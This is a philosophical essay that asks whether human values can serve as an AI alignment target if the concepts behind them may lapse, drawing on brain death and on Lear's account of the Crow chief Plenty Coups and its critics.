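# Preserving human values when transformative AI may make the concepts behind them obsolete

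## How can a value stop making sense?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. A traveller who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible does not want it to run red lights, and an aligned car would stop at them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the task into the technical question of how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative question of which values to encode.

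Both parts assume that the words people use for their values still describe something, which is usually true. But people state many of their values in concepts such as work, achievement, merit and honour, which make sense only within certain ways of living, and those ways of living can end. Transformative AI is AI that changes the conditions of human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Systems that did most of what people now do for pay would probably qualify, and they might also end the ways of living that some of these concepts depend on.

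### Thick and thin concepts

Philosophers divide evaluative concepts into thin and thick. A thin concept, such as good or right, has little descriptive content, so someone who hears only that an act was bad learns almost nothing about what happened. A thick concept both describes and evaluates, and it depends on a way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses "selfish" as an example. To call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in some way and that the person put herself ahead of others.

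The label "thick" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) gives coward, lie, brutality and gratitude as examples. He describes such concepts as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". For example, what a soldier did determines whether he was a coward, and if he was, his comrades have a reason not to rely on him.

On one account, a concept that both describes and evaluates has two separable parts, a neutral description and an attitude of approval or disapproval. If that were right, a value might outlast the way of life it came from, because people could attach the same attitude to something else. Williams replied that there is no reason to expect a neutral description that picks out the same cases as the concept. To judge whether a new act is cowardly, one has to understand why people single out cowards. An outsider such as an anthropologist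 can do this without sharing the value, but only by imagining its point as the people who hold it see it.

Philosophers still disagree about how the descriptive and evaluative sides of a thick concept combine. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of those in the debate accept that a thick concept has some descriptive conditions that a case must meet. If cases that meet those conditions stop occurring, the concept no longer applies to anything, whichever theory of its meaning is correct.

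### What a value rests on

The cases often come from a practice, a shared activity whose rules and standards determine what counts as doing something. For example, moving a piece of carved wood counts as checkmate only in a game of chess.

Suppose a town has a guild of coopers, who make barrels by hand. Its members think it right to defer to the senior men, and a young cooper hopes to become one of them. This value depends on the concept of seniority, the standing a cooper earns through long years of work. The concept depends on a practice of apprenticeships, ranks and a custom by which the senior man settles quarrels over bad work. Without that practice, forty years of work would not give a cooper seniority. The practice depends in turn on material conditions: barrels are hard to make, the skill takes a decade to learn, and brewers will pay for it.

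Now a factory opens, and a worker with a week's training can make a better barrel for a tenth of the price. The brewers buy from the factory. The guild stops taking apprentices because it has nothing to offer them, and after some years only a few old men remain. One of them still has his forty years of experience, but he has no juniors and no quarrels to settle. He is old and skilled and perhaps much loved, but he is no longer senior in any sense the guild would have recognised, and his granddaughter cannot become senior either, however hard she tries.

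The guild might live on as a dining club that ranks its members by year of entry. Williams's point about neutral descriptions suggests why that may not rescue the concept. At first, "years since entry" picks out the same men as the old concept, but then the club has to decide whether a member who spent ten years at sea keeps his place. The working guild would have asked whether his skill and judgment had kept up. The club has no such basis for deciding and must simply make a rule. It is open to dispute whether its members have the old concept in a new setting or a new concept under an old name.

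Material changes do not always make values stop making sense in this way. Better saws would not have affected the coopers' ranks, but the factory undermined them because it removed their purpose.

People speak loosely of "losing" a value in at least four situations, and the guild can illustrate each:

1. People fail to live up to the value. A young cooper mocks his elders and knows that he shouldn't.
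2. People stop holding it. The younger members decide that the best craftsman should have the last word, whatever his age. Williams thought that stepping back to examine a thick concept often unseats it. Since he also thought that people can know things by using such concepts well, he concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".
3. People hold it but cannot act on it. The town closes the workshops for five years. Every cooper can say who is next in line for promotion, and they wait.
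4. Nothing any longer counts as acting on it. This is the guild after the factory.

The last of these is conceptual loss, in which people can no longer act, judge or plan by a concept they used to live by. While it is happening, it can look just like a temporary closure, because a cooper in the factory's first year can't be sure that the trade won't recover. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask what people would have to restore. The town can reopen the workshops by a vote, but undoing the factory's effect would mean bringing back the need for handmade barrels, and with it a good part of the old economy.

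Conceptual loss also differs from value change, which is a change in what people care about, whatever its cause and whether or not they would endorse it. The old cooper may care about seniority as much as ever, and a survey of the guild's values before and after the factory might find no difference.

The guild is an invented example, and far milder than the best-documented real case, that of the Crow of Montana. Crow warriors won honour by counting coups, feats such as touching an armed enemy in battle, until the way of life that gave those feats their meaning ended.

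### The ventilator and the word "dead"

Technology has unsettled far more basic concepts than seniority, including death. For most of history, people could tell that someone was dead by the absence of breath and heartbeat. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, 1968) explains that this worked because the brain died within minutes once breathing and heartbeat stopped, so the heart was an accurate enough sign of the state of the rest of the body. The mechanical ventilator made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating when the brain had no prospect of recovery. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes such patients as dead if judged by brain activity and unaided breathing, but alive if judged by heartbeat.

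Courts had not allowed for such a case. The committee recounts a suit that the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided in 1958. A car crash had killed a man immediately and left his wife in a coma until she died 17 days later. The petitioner argued that, according to modern medical science, the two had died together because both lost their "power to will" in the same instant. The court refused to hear the evidence and took it as settled that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

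Ten years later the Harvard committee, mostly physicians but with a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science among them, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. It argued that patients who would never wake were a heavy burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and that the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation. To meet the criterion, a patient must show no response even to intense pain, make no movements, make no effort to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator, and have no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity confirms the finding where the equipment is available. Doctors must first rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs as causes, and must repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

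The committee also said that doctors should declare the patient dead before switching off the ventilator. Otherwise, they would be switching it off on someone who was still alive under the law at the time. The concept of death therefore determined whether switching off the ventilator ended a treatment or came close to killing. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) argues that the ventilator made new choices possible, but the new concept of "brain death" let people treat some of those choices as permissible, including taking organs for transplant while the donor's heart still beat.

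People disagreed about whether the committee had changed what death is or only how doctors detect it. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, took the second, more modest view. According to *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025), he held that defining death was a matter for philosophy and theology, while the criteria for declaring it were a technical matter that doctors could revise on their own. The philosopher Robert Veatch went much further, arguing that a human being dies when consciousness is gone for good, even if the body still breathes unaided. The drafters of the American model law of 1981 deliberately took no side. Thirty-seven states now have that law. An attempt to revise it began in 2020 but stopped in 2023 because the working group could not agree. It is somewhat reassuring that hospitals have managed for half a century without a settled answer, because it shows that people can repair a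 concept well enough to use it while still disagreeing about what it means.

### Do technologies change concepts?

The ventilator has become a standard example in the study of socially disruptive technologies. In business writing, a disruptive technology is one that overturns a market. Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, widens the term to cover technologies that upset institutions, values and basic categories of thought. The floppy disk transformed an industry without challenging any fundamental concept, whereas the ventilator challenged the distinction between life and death, a change Hopster calls "deep disruption". Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026), in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, argue that the harm is to people's capacity to orient themselves morally and act together, though they allow that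 a disruption may still lead to moral progress.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2023 book on these technologies, van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues use the term "conceptual disruption" for a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise the concept. Often, people are unsure how to classify a case, as when doctors did not know what to call a patient with a heartbeat but no brain activity. In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, Hopster et al. (2023) borrow a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom the single concept of justice allows many conceptions, or rival interpretations. Some technologies may add new conceptions without leading people to revise the concept itself.

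The philosopher Guido Löhr doubts that anyone needs to settle whether a technology has changed a concept or only our conception of it. In *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023), he proposes looking at a network of concepts and the inferences that connect them. Before the ventilator, people could infer from "her heart is beating" that "she is alive", and from there that "the doctors must go on treating her" and "nobody may take her heart". Afterwards the first inference no longer held in every case, and people had to work out again what followed from what. That was disruptive whether or not the word "dead" kept its meaning.

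Löhr's proposal also shows how the ventilator differs from the coopers' factory. On the ward, one inference failed while the others held, and a committee could fill the gap. In the guild, every inference from "he is senior" to what someone should do failed at once. Everyone still knew how to classify the old man, so an account of disruption as uncertainty would miss his case. *What is conceptual disruption?* defines disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of concepts, which fits his case better. The ventilator is therefore good evidence that a machine can disturb a concept as basic as death, but weak evidence that a machine can make a concept obsolete.

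### The question for alignment

AI may do both kinds of damage. It already makes some classifications doubtful; Hopster lists agency, personhood, autonomy and creativity among the concepts under pressure. It might also do to work or achievement what the factory did to seniority. That depends partly on how much human work it can take over, and it has begun to take over some work that calls for judgment. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, report that researchers who train and evaluate AI models are replacing human annotators, who label data and rate models' answers, with AI-generated data and AI judges.

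Alignment research is not well placed to notice when a value stops making sense. Ahmed and colleagues examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on "preferences" instead. Data on preferences would record the old cooper's attachment to seniority, but not the fact that nothing could satisfy it any more. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) recommends that systems learn people's concepts along with their values, but this is not enough if some of what they learn may lapse. Falling back on thin concepts has a different drawback, since "do what is good" will never go out of date but gives an engineer very little to build.

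The question, then, is this: can "human values" be a target for alignment if some of the concepts that express them may lapse?

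## What happened to the Crow when their way of life ended?

Philosophers mostly know the Crow of Montana through Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006). Lear is a philosopher and psychoanalyst, and his book centers on the words "After this nothing happened," from the life story of the Crow chief Plenty Coups.

### From the hunt to the reservation

The Crow, who call themselves Apsáalooke, followed the buffalo across the northern Plains and fought other tribes for the land where the herds grazed. Their main rivals were the Sioux, who outnumbered them and were expanding. According to American Heritage's *Indian Leader*, the two peoples had been at war long before the army officer George Custer arrived, so the Crow welcomed him. In 1876 Plenty Coups and his men rode with General George Crook against the Sioux. He lost two horses under him in the fight on the Rosebud River, according to Time's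 *Aborigine*, a review of his life story.

The alliance did not save the hunt, and by the mid-1880s the buffalo were gone and the Crow were living on a reservation. The philosopher Nader Chokr points out in a 2007 review of *Radical Hope* that nobody had defeated them in battle or driven them off their land by force. But the US government forbade the tribes to make war on one another or to hunt in the traditional way, and made them live under entirely new conditions, as Lear writes in his preface to the German edition, *Radikale Hoffnung* (2023).

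Plenty Coups (1848–1932) lived about half his life on each side of this change. In 1927 he told his story to his friend Frank Linderman, a Montana writer, who published it as *Plenty-Coups* (1930). He talked freely about war and horse-stealing but stopped when he reached the disappearance of the buffalo. *The Chickadee Dream* (Shuvera, 2017) reprints what he said when Linderman urged him to go on. He said that once the herds had gone, his people's hearts "fell to the ground", and that after this nothing happened and people hardly sang any more. He added that Linderman had seen the rest and knew it as well as he did.

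In the ordinary sense, a great deal had happened. In those forty years Plenty Coups had led his people into farming and gone to Washington to defend their land. When the United States entered the First World War, he urged young Crow men to enlist, and the government later chose him to lay a wreath at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. He can hardly have forgotten all this, so what did he mean?

### Counting coups

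Plenty Coups's Crow name, Alaxchiiaahush, means "many achievements". His grandfather gave him the name after dreaming that the boy would have a long and courageous life. White settlers called him Plenty Coups, from "coup", the French word for a blow.

The Crow recognised four main war honours: striking an enemy (the coup in the narrow sense), capturing an enemy's gun, cutting loose a horse tethered in an enemy camp, and leading a successful war party. A man had to earn each at least once to rank as a chief. The Curtis Legacy Foundation credits Medicine Crow, who was born in the same year as Plenty Coups, with three first coups, five guns, two tethered horses and ten successful war parties. In one fight he killed a Nez Percé warrior, was the first to strike him and took his gun. The strike and the gun each counted as a regular honour. The killing also brought him distinction, but it was not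 one of the four.

These honours followed rules that everybody knew, which made counting coups a practice in the same sense as chess. If several men struck the same enemy, the first got the most credit. If the enemy recaptured a stolen horse, the theft no longer counted. Plains warriors cut a notch in a coup stick for each success. According to the Buffalo Bill Center of the West's *Counting Coup on the Plains and Overseas* (2016), a man who came back unhurt received an eagle feather, while a wounded man's feather was marked with red pigment and meant a lesser honour. The anthropologist Robert Lowie's *The Religion of the Crow Indians* (1922) reports that when two men claimed the same deed, they swore oaths to the Sun.

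The act that matters most to Lear is planting the coup stick. The philosopher Charles Taylor explains in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books that a warrior facing the enemy drove the stick into the ground to mark a line. From then on, the warrior had to hold the line or die there.

Lear explains this by the Crow's nomadic life. Any group has to establish its boundaries, but those of nomadic hunters shift as they travel. The hunters still have to claim the animals inside those boundaries and drive off rivals who claim the same herds. Without fences or surveys, such a boundary depends on enemies respecting it. Lear calls counting coups "the minimal act that forces recognition of boundaries from the other side". The warrior first wanted the enemy to acknowledge the boundary, and then wanted the enemy's scalp as a token of that acknowledgment.

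The idea of marking a boundary fits the planted stick better than it fits some of the other honours. A man who crept into a distant camp at night to cut a horse's tether was not marking a Crow boundary, and striking a woman counted as a coup just as striking a warrior did. But Lear's argument depends only on the weaker claim that each honour required enemies, meaning independent peoples who had their own camps, guns and horses and were likely to fight back.

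### How far war reached into Crow life

When the Crow could no longer count coups, the loss affected most of Crow life, not only young men. Lowie, who visited the Crow repeatedly between 1907 and 1916, wrote that war concerned the whole population "from cradle to grave", in a passage that Taylor quotes from Lear's book.

War shaped Crow lives from the time children were named, since girls as well as boys took their names from some famous man's exploit. Children played at war too. Boys would kill a young coyote and bring back a lock of its hair, and have the girls dance as women danced over a scalp. They also had their own society, modelled on the men's military societies. A wife gained honour from her husband's deeds and displayed his shield in public. Even a man who ran off with somebody else's wife would give her a coup stick to hold. When a warrior died in battle, his mother's mourning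 did more than anything else to get a party sent out to avenge him.

Some Crow women fought. In her life story, *Pretty-shield*, the medicine woman Pretty Shield describes two who went to the Rosebud in 1876. Finds-them-and-kills-them stood over a wounded Crow man and fired at the Sioux as fast as she could load. The-other-magpie came home singing with a long coup stick in her hand.

Crow religion was also tied to war, so it offered no refuge. The Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. In theory every war party began with a dream or vision, and people prayed mostly about war because success in life depended largely on it. Lowie describes "medicines", sacred objects such as a feather that a man received in a vision to keep him safe in battle. His neighbours had not shared the vision, so they judged the feather by results and would pay him for a copy if he kept coming back unhurt.

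When the fighting stopped, the Crow also lost what they usually prayed about and the usual proof that a prayer had worked. They lost the source of their children's names and much of what made one marriage more honourable than another.

### What "nothing happened" could mean

Plenty Coups said that nothing happened after the buffalo went. The natural reading is that he was a grieving old man who no longer enjoyed life. The philosophical principle of charity supports this reading. When people say something that looks false, a charitable listener looks for something true that they could reasonably have meant. Things plainly did happen after the buffalo went, so on this reading Plenty Coups must have been describing how he felt.

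Lear thinks this psychological reading is charitable in the wrong way. As Chokr sets out the argument, Plenty Coups made a claim about the world, and the listener has replaced it with a claim about Plenty Coups's state of mind. Reading the sentence as a figure of speech for "our way of life ended" comes closer, but it doesn't explain what it is for a way of life to end, which is the hard part. Lear therefore takes the most radical reading he can find and works out what would have to be the case for it to be true. He does not claim to have proved that Plenty Coups meant it, and in the German preface he calls the book a thought experiment, not a factual study.

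The argument starts with what counts as something happening. People tell their life stories through the events that matter to them, which they identify using the concepts they live by. For a Crow man, these events would include a raid, a coup, a vision that sent him to war, and a son taking his first gun. Each of these depended on hunting and fighting. Once intertribal war had ended, Lear writes, "nothing can count as counting coups".

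His claim is stronger than saying that nobody could succeed at it any more, and he explains the difference with an example. Suppose a man orders a buffalo burger in a restaurant, and the waiter tells him he can't have one because somebody has killed the last buffalo. The man has still placed an order, though it was refused. Now suppose he lives in a future without restaurants, where nobody has a use for the word "ordering" any longer. He can say "one buffalo burger, please" to anyone, but he won't have placed an order that anyone could fill or refuse.

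A warrior who planted his stick and died defending it was like the man in the first restaurant. He tried and failed, and his failure was an event in Crow history, perhaps a glorious one. On the reservation, even failing was no longer possible. A man might drive a stick into the ground and refuse to move, but no enemy would come to respect or cross the line, and there was no herd behind it to protect. Lear says the movements that had once made up a brave act would now be "a somewhat pathetic expression of nostalgia". The four words can therefore be read literally. Neither victory nor defeat was possible, so the kinds of events that Crow stories were about could no longer happen.

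The legal ban on fighting alone does not explain this. People can break a law, and a raid that ended in jail would still have been a raid. A ban alone would have been like the town closing the coopers' workshops. To bring back coups, the government would have had to restore the herds and the free, armed peoples who competed for them. Lear may not keep the two kinds of loss apart. In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus finds him wavering between a life that has become impossible and one that has become unintelligible.

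Lear argues that people can understand a concept in theory and still be unable to use it in practice. This is his reply to the objection that Plenty Coups clearly remembered what a coup was and explained it to Linderman at length. The Crow could look back, see what courage had been and long for it, but they could not use that understanding to decide what to do next.

*Spring, Week 5 Meeting* (2008), a set of notes on a talk Lear gave to a Martin Heidegger study group, records how he illustrated the point with marriage. A woman may find that her own marriage, or the whole idea of marriage, no longer makes sense to her. Both are facts about her psychology. But if her society's rulers had abolished all intimacy and sexual reproduction, nothing she did with anyone could make her married, even if she remembered exactly what marriage was and still believed in it. Lear thinks the Crow were in this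 last position. On this view, a cheerful Crow had suffered the loss as much as a despairing one.

Most modern readers find it hard to imagine how far such a loss could spread, so Taylor offers a comparison. If classical music vanished overnight, a virtuoso violinist would lose what mattered most to her, but she could still be a wife, earn money or work for a political movement, because success in those things never depended on the violin. The Crow had far fewer roles that were independent of their old way of life. Taylor observes that a former warrior still had children, but it was unclear what he should do as a father if he could not hand on a warrior's skills. It was also unclear what it now took to be a chief.

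Pretty Shield said, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand." She had food to find and a family to raise, but in Lear's reading, she had no sense of what kind of life she would be living if she did these things well.

### The dream of the chickadee

Plenty Coups led the Crow for decades with evident purpose, although a man with no usable idea of a good life would seem to have no reason to prefer one policy to another. Lear finds the explanation in a dream Plenty Coups had when he was about nine.

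Crow boys went alone into the mountains to seek a vision, and Plenty Coups went to the Crazy Mountains. The theologians Stanley Hauerwas and David Toole, reviewing *Radical Hope* in The Christian Century, retell what he saw. The buffalo disappeared into a hole in the ground, and strange spotted animals, which were cattle, came out in their place. Then a storm struck a forest and left a single tree standing. The tree held the lodge of the chickadee, a small bird that the Crow admired for its willingness to listen. A voice explained that the Chickadee-person is least in strength but strongest of mind. He survives by watching how others succeed and fail, and learning from it.

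By custom, the boy told his dream to the elders, and Yellow Bear, the wisest of them, interpreted it in front of the others. He said that the buffalo would disappear for good and white men would take over the country. The tribes that fought them had all lost, but if the Crow listened as the chickadee listens, they might escape that fate and keep their lands. Shuvera stresses that because the dream was shared and interpreted publicly, it then belonged to the whole tribe, which could use it to plan.

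The prophecy looks suspiciously accurate, and Linderman heard it only after it had come true. But Medicine Crow reported a similar vision. At eighteen he fasted for four days, and a spirit resembling a white man told him that the buffalo would disappear and that many white men would come with cattle, horses and steamboats. His account also dates from after the event. Even if both men remembered their visions as more accurate than they were, the accounts suggest that the Crow were using their own religious practices to think about the end of the buffalo well before it came. Lear reads Plenty Coups's dream as a response to anxiety, a way for the tribe to take in a danger it did not yet have words for, and this reading does not require the dream to be supernatural.

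Lear is struck by how little the dream prescribed. A Crow who followed the chickadee did not learn whether to farm or what a respected man would be like in fifty years. According to Chokr, the only substantive commitment Lear finds in the dream is that something good will come of listening to others and learning from them in the right way.

### Radical hope and a thinner courage

Lear draws from this his central idea of radical hope, which is hope for a good future that one does not yet have the concepts to describe. A Crow parent in 1885 might have hoped that her grandchildren would flourish as Crow, but she could not have said what that would consist of, because flourishing as a Crow had meant hunting, war and the honours that went with them. Someone who hopes to recover from an illness, by contrast, knows what it would be like to be well. Lear distinguishes radical hope from hoping for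 a drastic outcome and from staying hopeful in great hardship, two more ordinary things that people might call by the same name.

But hope without courage would not have been enough, and the Crow idea of courage had broken down along with their way of life. The Crow had raised their boys to hold a line to the death and to feel shame at giving ground, but giving ground was now the wise course. Borrowing the white man's idea of courage would not have helped much, because people raised as Crow had no reason to be moved by it.

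Lear's solution is that Plenty Coups worked with a thinner concept of courage, which he reached through Crow tradition. Lear explains this concept using Aristotle, who also thought courage belonged first to the battlefield and placed it between cowardice and rashness. Lear keeps that structure but changes the danger. He argues that human beings always long for good things they only partly understand, and pursue them in a world where they may turn out to be badly wrong. Going forward while recognizing that risk takes courage. In Taylor's summary, the coward is afraid to look at what is happening, and the rash man relieves his feelings with an outburst. People can show this kind of courage without fighting enemies or marking a line in the ground with a stick.

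This courage is thinner than the old kind, but not nearly as thin as "good" or "right". It still rules some conduct out, such as a chief telling comforting lies about the buffalo. The chickadee also gave the Crow a reason to care about it. They already honoured the bird and trusted visions, so a chief could urge them to listen and adapt without asking them to become someone else. Plenty Coups offered them "a traditional way of going forward", in a phrase that Chokr quotes from the book.

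Lear holds that such hope does not require belief in Providence or in any doctrine about where history is going. Taylor is less certain that people can sustain it without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience. The Crow case can't settle the disagreement, because Plenty Coups and his people believed they were under God's protection.

### Telling hope from wishful thinking

Lear recognizes that people can easily fake hope when they can't say what they are hoping for, so he devotes the last part of the book, *Critique of abysmal reasoning*, to when radical hope is legitimate. He distinguishes it from mere optimism, asks whether it took courage and imagination, looks at how things turned out, and ends with a reply to Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader who made the opposite choice.

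The main test is whether the hope is based on what is really happening. Plenty Coups's dream passes because it included the bad news that the buffalo would not come back, and he acted on that belief for the rest of his life. He was also unsentimental about his allies. He said the Crow had sided with the Americans because they saw that "this course was the only one which might save our beautiful country", not out of love for the Americans or hatred of the Sioux.

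Hope should also lead to practical steps that could plausibly do some good. Plenty Coups urged young Crow to get an education, saying of the white man, "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again." He also took delegations to Washington, which succeeded in keeping large territories under Crow control. Lear takes this as evidence that history vindicated him. Hauerwas and Toole quote a careful version of the claim, that the Crow arguably did better by following his advice than they would have done by any other strategy. Chokr wonders whether "vindicated" is the right word, given what later happened to the Crow.

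Sitting Bull had led his people to victory over Custer at the Little Bighorn in 1876, and he thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Around 1890 he supported the Ghost Dance, a religious movement that began when the holy man Wovoka had a vision and spread through many western tribes. Its followers danced to bring back the buffalo and make the whites disappear. Plenty Coups opposed it. Lear remarks that in a sense the two chiefs had the same dream, since both saw the ghosts of the buffalo, but Plenty Coups concluded that the herds had gone forever and Sitting Bull that they were returning.

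Lear criticizes the followers of the Ghost Dance for mistaking a wish for reality. They expected the world to change by magic, and the movement gave them nothing to do but dance. He says this "turning away from reality", a phrase he takes from Freud, led the Sioux to disaster. Police killed Sitting Bull in December 1890 while arresting him, and the last of his followers surrendered.

Reviewers disagree about whether Lear judges between the two men. Taylor reports that Lear declines to do so and insists that both deserve respect, though Taylor himself thinks the book shows Plenty Coups to have been "more rooted in reality". Hauerwas and Toole think Lear does judge between them, and as Christians they side with the martyr. Freud's phrase is hard to read as neutral.

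The comparison with Sitting Bull is also imperfect. The Crow had fought beside the US Army and the Sioux had fought against it, so by 1890 Sitting Bull could not have obtained Plenty Coups's terms just by listening like a chickadee. Judging a choice by its results also doesn't help anyone who still has to make it. A Crow elder in the 1880s could have applied only two of Lear's tests: whether the chief was facing the facts and whether his plans could work.

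That elder would have had one more thing to consider, because Plenty Coups's hope had slightly more content than the definition of radical hope suggests. Yellow Bear had said that the Crow might keep their lands, and anyone could check on a map whether they did. The dream did not show how to live well there. The Ghost Dancers could describe their good future in detail, but every detail came from the life that had just ended.

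## Did the Crow lose their concepts, or only the chance to use them?

In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009), written with the philosopher Sean Kelly, Hubert Dreyfus distinguishes two conditions that he thinks Lear conflates. A way of life is impossible when people can no longer live it, and unintelligible when they no longer see why anyone would want to. People can still know exactly what was good about a way of life that has become impossible. Dreyfus suspected that much of the loss Lear describes is of this kind, although Lear's boldest claims require the way of life to have become unintelligible.

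### Losing a loved one and falling out of love

Dreyfus explains the difference by comparing two ways love can end. Someone who loses the person he loves can't have his old life back, but he knows why he wanted it and would return to it if he could. Someone who has fallen out of love can't understand what he saw in the other person, and would be embarrassed if she came back. Nostalgia is therefore a sign that people still understand what was good about the old days.

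Dreyfus then applies this to Lear's restaurant example. A customer whose order the waiter refuses can miss buffalo burgers, and so can someone living in a world without restaurants, so Dreyfus counts both as cases of impossibility. His example of unintelligibility is a person who has built her life around buffalo burgers and is then "born again" as a crusading vegetarian. She finds it disgusting, even inconceivable, that anyone should want to order one.

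By this test, the Crow's loss was like losing a loved one. Plenty Coups enjoyed telling Linderman about raids and stolen horses, and Lear's own remark that planting a coup stick on the reservation would be nostalgic implies that the man planting it still cared about the practice. Dreyfus asks whether Plenty Coups, in leaving his coup stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier in 1921, meant that a life of heroic fighting was no longer possible, or that he no longer saw why anyone would fight over land and take scalps. Krieg (1966), in *Chief Plenty Coups*, describes him laying down his headdress along with the stick at a ceremony honouring a man who had died in battle. He is unlikely to have chosen that occasion to say that fighting made no sense.

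In *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009), Lear argues that the Crow faced a breakdown of practical intelligibility, meaning they could no longer use their concepts to decide what to do. He thinks this is easy to overlook because people tend to frame the problem in terms of theoretical reason.

This reply works against the argument from nostalgia, because longing for something shows only that one understands it in theory. Dreyfus's widower is also a poor match for a Crow warrior in 1890. The widower could marry again, and people around him still marry, but neither the warrior nor anyone he knew had enemies they could strike. "Impossible" can therefore mean either that people lack an opportunity or that nothing they could do would count, and these are different losses.

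But the reply conflicts with Lear's book, which says that the Crow "lost the concepts with which they would construct a narrative", in a passage that Taylor quotes. If the Crow could still explain those concepts to Linderman at length, they still had them in the ordinary sense and had lost only a use for them. The two descriptions suggest different futures. The vegetarian won't go back to the restaurant even if the herds return, but people who understand a concept and miss it may take it up again once they find something to apply it to.

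Nancy Sherman, the other philosopher Lear was answering, treats *Radical Hope* as a study of a people's character under collapse. She asks what it means for a nation to go on when the concepts it has lived by are gone. The answer depends on what the Crow did afterwards and how far anyone can trust the record, so analysing the word "intelligible" can't settle it.

### One old man, through an interpreter

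The evidence that the Crow lost their concepts relies heavily on four English words, "After this nothing happened." Plenty Coups was nearly eighty when he said this in Crow to an interpreter, and Linderman wrote it up in English. *Hearing Native Voices*, a Montana Office of Public Instruction lesson plan on Crow and Sioux speeches, warns teachers that translators sometimes edited or summarized what they heard, or changed it without meaning to. It treats the surviving texts as close approximations. A close approximation is good enough for a speech about land, but it is weak support for an argument that depends on taking "happened" literally.

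The rest of the passage doesn't support the literal reading. In the fuller version that Hauerwas and Toole quote, Plenty Coups tells Linderman, "You saw what happened to us when the buffalo went away." So he or his interpreter used "happened" in its everyday sense in the same passage as the remark that nothing happened. He may simply have been explaining to a friend why he would end the story there. Linderman was one of several writers then trying to record Indian life as it had been before the reservations. Plenty Coups could reasonably have thought that Linderman hadn't come to hear about parts of reservation life such as leases and potatoes.

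Plenty Coups had no second thoughts about his policy toward the whites, according to the National Park Service's *Chief Plenty Coups*. He also said of those years, "When I think back, my heart sings because we acted as we did." He could have said this and still mourned the buffalo, since people are often proud of how they handled a disaster. But it is an odd remark from a man who thought nothing since then had counted as an event.

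Lear offered his reading of Plenty Coups only as a thought experiment. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview about the book, he describes his question as "What might he have meant if he was trying to say something true?" This protects Lear from the charge of misreading his source, but it also means that Plenty Coups's words can't prove that the Crow, or anyone else, actually suffered the loss Lear describes. At most they show that such a loss is conceivable. Evidence of whether it occurred has to come from Crow history.

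Some reviewers think Lear should have cared more about the history. Hauerwas and Toole quote his statement that he is "not primarily concerned with what actually happened to the Crow tribe". They call his insights "unwittingly parasitic upon genocide", because he uses the Crow to advise the same American culture that destroyed their way of life. Andrea Tucker, reviewing the book in the journal *Practical Matters* in 2009, more gently wonders whether Lear could have used the methods of social research while still doing philosophical anthropology. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025) remembered teaching the book to history graduate students at Northwestern University, who debated whether it was history, anthropology or something else.

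Crow readers, who had the most at stake, responded to the book differently, taking up the question of survival rather than the theory of concepts. Soon after publication, the faculty of Little Bighorn College, the tribal college, invited Lear to speak, and students and elders packed the room. By his account in the Notre Dame interview, he had been talking for less than thirty seconds when an elder asked, "Who are your people?" Lear said that he was Jewish, and that his ancestors had been escaping from Europe at about the time the Crow were moving onto the reservation. The audience then asked how the Jews had survived. They weren't sure that the Crow would still be there in fifty years, and they wanted practical advice.

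### What happened after nothing happened

Fighting continued after the Crow settled. Krieg describes a night in February 1884 when Plenty Coups and a few companions chased a band of Piegans who had stolen Crow horses. They caught the Piegans and, by Plenty Coups's account, killed two. Two years later, white thieves stole his livestock. He tracked them into Wyoming, waited until they were busy skinning a stolen steer, and took back his horses, along with the thieves' horses, saddles and tent. A Billings newspaper reported that he started home "feeling very proud". Taking horses from an enemy's camp was close to one of the four war honours, though Krieg does not report whether anyone counted it as one.

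By then Plenty Coups was also a farmer. In 1883 he told visiting senators that he had planted his corn himself. Two years later he showed off enormous potatoes in Billings, where he bought a forty-dollar cook stove. At a council in 1890 he set out terms for the cattlemen who leased Crow land. Those who didn't pay were to leave, and the rest were to hire Crow for half their ranch hands, at the same wages as white men.

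A speech by Plenty Coups bears on whether the Crow could still use their old concepts. When his people depended on government rations, he reportedly told them that they had been brave men and had turned into pigs, and that self-pity had "stolen your courage". He told them to stop mourning the buffalo, purify themselves in the sweat lodge, pray for forgiveness and go to work. Krieg takes the speech from an unnamed earlier writer, so it may have been embellished. If it is roughly accurate, Plenty Coups was using courage and shame to tell people what to do next, which a breakdown of practical intelligibility should have prevented. Lear could reply that this was already the thinner courage he credits to Plenty Coups. But then the old and new concepts overlapped, and a listener could follow Plenty Coups from one to the other within one speech.

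The longest struggle was over land. According to the National Park Service, the reservation had shrunk from 38 million acres to 1.8 million by the early twentieth century. In 1910 Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana introduced a bill to open the remaining land to white homesteaders. Plenty Coups knew he needed young men who understood the law, so he called on Robert Yellowtail. They fought the bill until they defeated it in 1917.

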